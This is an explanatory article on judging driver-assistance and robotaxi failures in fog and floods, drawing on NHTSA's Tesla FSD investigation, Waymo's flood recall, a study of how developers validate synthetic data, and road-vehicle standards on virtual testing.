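NHTSA's investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance system, FSD, shows several of these steps failing together. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, so there is no radar to detect what the cameras miss. Tesla added software meant to detect when the cameras can't see well and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either didn't detect the problem or gave no alert until immediately before impact. A car at 100 km/h travels 28 metres for each second the alert is delayed.

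A generated test could also cover that warning software, and would be easier to label than a test of pedestrian detection. The developer only has to know whether the fog is thick enough to require a warning, not where every object is. The test would also need harmless haze and clear scenes, because drivers may learn to ignore a system that warns too often. NHTSA has asked Tesla for the software's counts of correct warnings, false alarms and misses. It has also asked why Tesla changed one visibility alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime.

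Tesla's analysis found that a later software update might have affected three of the nine crashes that NHTSA had identified. The update wouldn't necessarily have prevented those three, and it might have made no difference to the other six.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall (Chakraborty, *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe*, 2026). In July it sent Tesla 24 requests. It then gave Tesla until 23 September to finish answering eight of them, including those for details of each crash and copies of Tesla's tests (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). By early December, NHTSA had apparently neither announced a recall nor closed the case.

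Several of the July requests match the steps from image error to harm. NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise an obstruction once it comes into view, how long after that it gives the alert, and how long after the alert it switches off. Finally, it asks how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the training, validation and test sets for two versions of the warning software.

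The agency counts a crash if the system was active at any time in the 15 seconds beforehand. This includes failed handovers that a narrower count would miss, such as a crash in which the system disengaged two seconds before impact and left the driver no time to respond.

### Waymo's robotaxis in floods

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit in San Antonio, Texas. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt. Waymo recalled the driving systems of 3,791 vehicles.

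The car would have passed a test that measured only whether it could detect floodwater. The fault lay in what the car did next, which a labelled photograph doesn't cover. Speed also seems to have been part of the trigger condition, since the recall concerns higher-speed roads, but a still image of a flooded lane doesn't show how fast the car is approaching. To find this fault with generated images, a developer would have had to feed them to the whole driving system and check whether the car stopped.

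Waymo's interim remedy reduced the cars' exposure to flooding instead of changing how they respond to water. On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather limits and map changes to stop operating at times and places with a high risk of flooding on faster roads. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall, it noted that a final remedy was still under development.

Flooding stopped Waymo's service again on 18 November 2026. Several of its robotaxis caused traffic jams in San Francisco because they couldn't navigate flooded streets, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (CBS News, 2026) attributes that day's suspension to heavy rain and local flooding. Five days later, Waymo paused its Bay Area service before the weather arrived, citing forecasts of severe storms and unusually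 high tides (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

The April and November incidents need different definitions of failure. A car that stops short of deep water avoids being swept away, but if it then blocks the street, it has failed as a taxi and may hold up an ambulance. A developer has to decide which outcomes count as failures before calculating a failure rate from any test, real or generated.

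### What incident records leave out

These records are valuable because the consequences are real and nobody had to imagine the circumstances beforehand. A team generating flood pictures might well vary the depth and colour of the water but not think to vary the speed limit. Once an incident has revealed a combination of conditions the team had missed, the team can generate many versions of it and check whether a fix works on all of them.

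Calculating a failure rate also requires knowing how many times the system encountered the condition, including the times when nothing went wrong. Waymo's recall report doesn't give the number of flooded lanes its cars had encountered on faster roads. If the San Antonio failure was the only one, the observed rate would be 10% for ten encounters and 0.01% for 10,000.

The Tesla inquiry has the same gap, because NHTSA asked for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode but not by weather. Even a complete answer would give only an overall crash rate per mile with the system active, with no separate rate for fog. The nine crashes also involved different kinds of poor visibility. The agency describes glare, fog and airborne dust as relatively common in driving, which may be true of glare and light fog, but dense fog is far rarer. A single rate for "reduced visibility" would therefore hide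 the mix of severities, which also distorts a test score.

The count of failures can also be incomplete. NHTSA suspects this is the case for Tesla, and companies can ask the agency to keep parts of their answers confidential. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, question how much the public can learn from redacted federal records.

None of these public records compares a failure rate predicted from generated images with what happened on the road, so they can't show whether such a test would have given warning. A company could find out by recording its prediction before the foggy or rainy season, then logging every encounter with the condition as well as every failure. If failures are rare, a single season might yield only a handful, but the log of encounters would still show how often each severity of fog or rain occurred.

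### How practitioners check synthetic data

Developers may also skip some of the checks available to them. For *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 people who build generative AI systems and 10 experts in responsible AI between May and August 2024. The participants came from 14 organisations in the United States.

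The builders most often validated synthetic data by looking through some of it, which they called "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One inspected examples every few weeks and often found that the generator hadn't followed its instructions. Another, who simulated user data, had no method for evaluating it. A third treated output as high quality if the generator's own confidence in it was above 90%, and acknowledged that this reasoning was circular. More rigorous checks, such as small studies with doctors or other specialists, were rare.

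Looking at examples can catch gross errors. One participant found that a tool meant to produce varied cultural stereotypes for safety tests wrote only about tacos, and traced the fault to a single example in the tool's instructions. But someone looking through fog pictures would be much less likely to notice that 33% show dense fog when only 5% should, since each picture may look convincing.

Participants also found it hard to define good synthetic data when they had no real data for comparison, as is usually the case when testing for floods. Some settled for counting how many generated examples differed from one another, although a thousand different examples can still miss the cases that matter. Companies prioritized generating data over validating it, and one participant admitted that people didn't want to do the checks because everything was so urgent. Some teams used the same or similar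 models to produce both training and evaluation data. Van Breugel and colleagues showed in experiments with tabular data that this practice can hide a model's faults.

Kapania and colleagues recruited participants through social networks, personal contacts and referrals, so the study can't show what share of developers work this way. Only three of the 19 builders worked mainly with something other than text, and the study doesn't cover driving systems specifically. A car maker with a safety department may well be more careful. The findings are still a good reason to ask how a company checked its images rather than assume it did so systematically.

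### When virtual tests count as evidence

Road-vehicle standards and regulations are meant to make such checks depend less on a team's habits. In outline, developers following ISO 21448 identify potential triggering conditions, test the scenarios they know to be hazardous, and argue that the remaining risk from unknown hazardous scenarios is acceptably low. They can use simulation, but they have to justify why it suits the purpose. For generated fog, they would need to justify both the appearance of the images and the range of fog densities.

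ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for AI in road vehicles, puts more emphasis on data. Broadly, developers have to set safety requirements for the dataset itself and then verify that it meets them. For example, a fog test might have to contain at least 100 images in each visibility band, with labels that people have checked against the source photographs. Both ISO documents are voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them.

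The UN's 2022 guidelines for validating automated driving combine virtual tests with track tests, road tests, audits of the manufacturer and monitoring after release. Under these guidelines, the manufacturer should show that its virtual tools are credible, partly by comparing their results with physical tests and stating where the tools are valid. UN negotiators had planned to adopt a broader regulation on automated driving systems in 2026, so which text applies may depend on when a manufacturer seeks approval.

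Generated images are easiest to compare with physical tests in the conditions where they are least needed. A manufacturer can compare its virtual rain with the rain in a test facility, but for a flooded 40 mph road it would have to flood a test track and send the car towards the water at that speed. Agreement in 10 centimetres of water wouldn't establish that the tool is valid in 50 centimetres, where the car may start to float.
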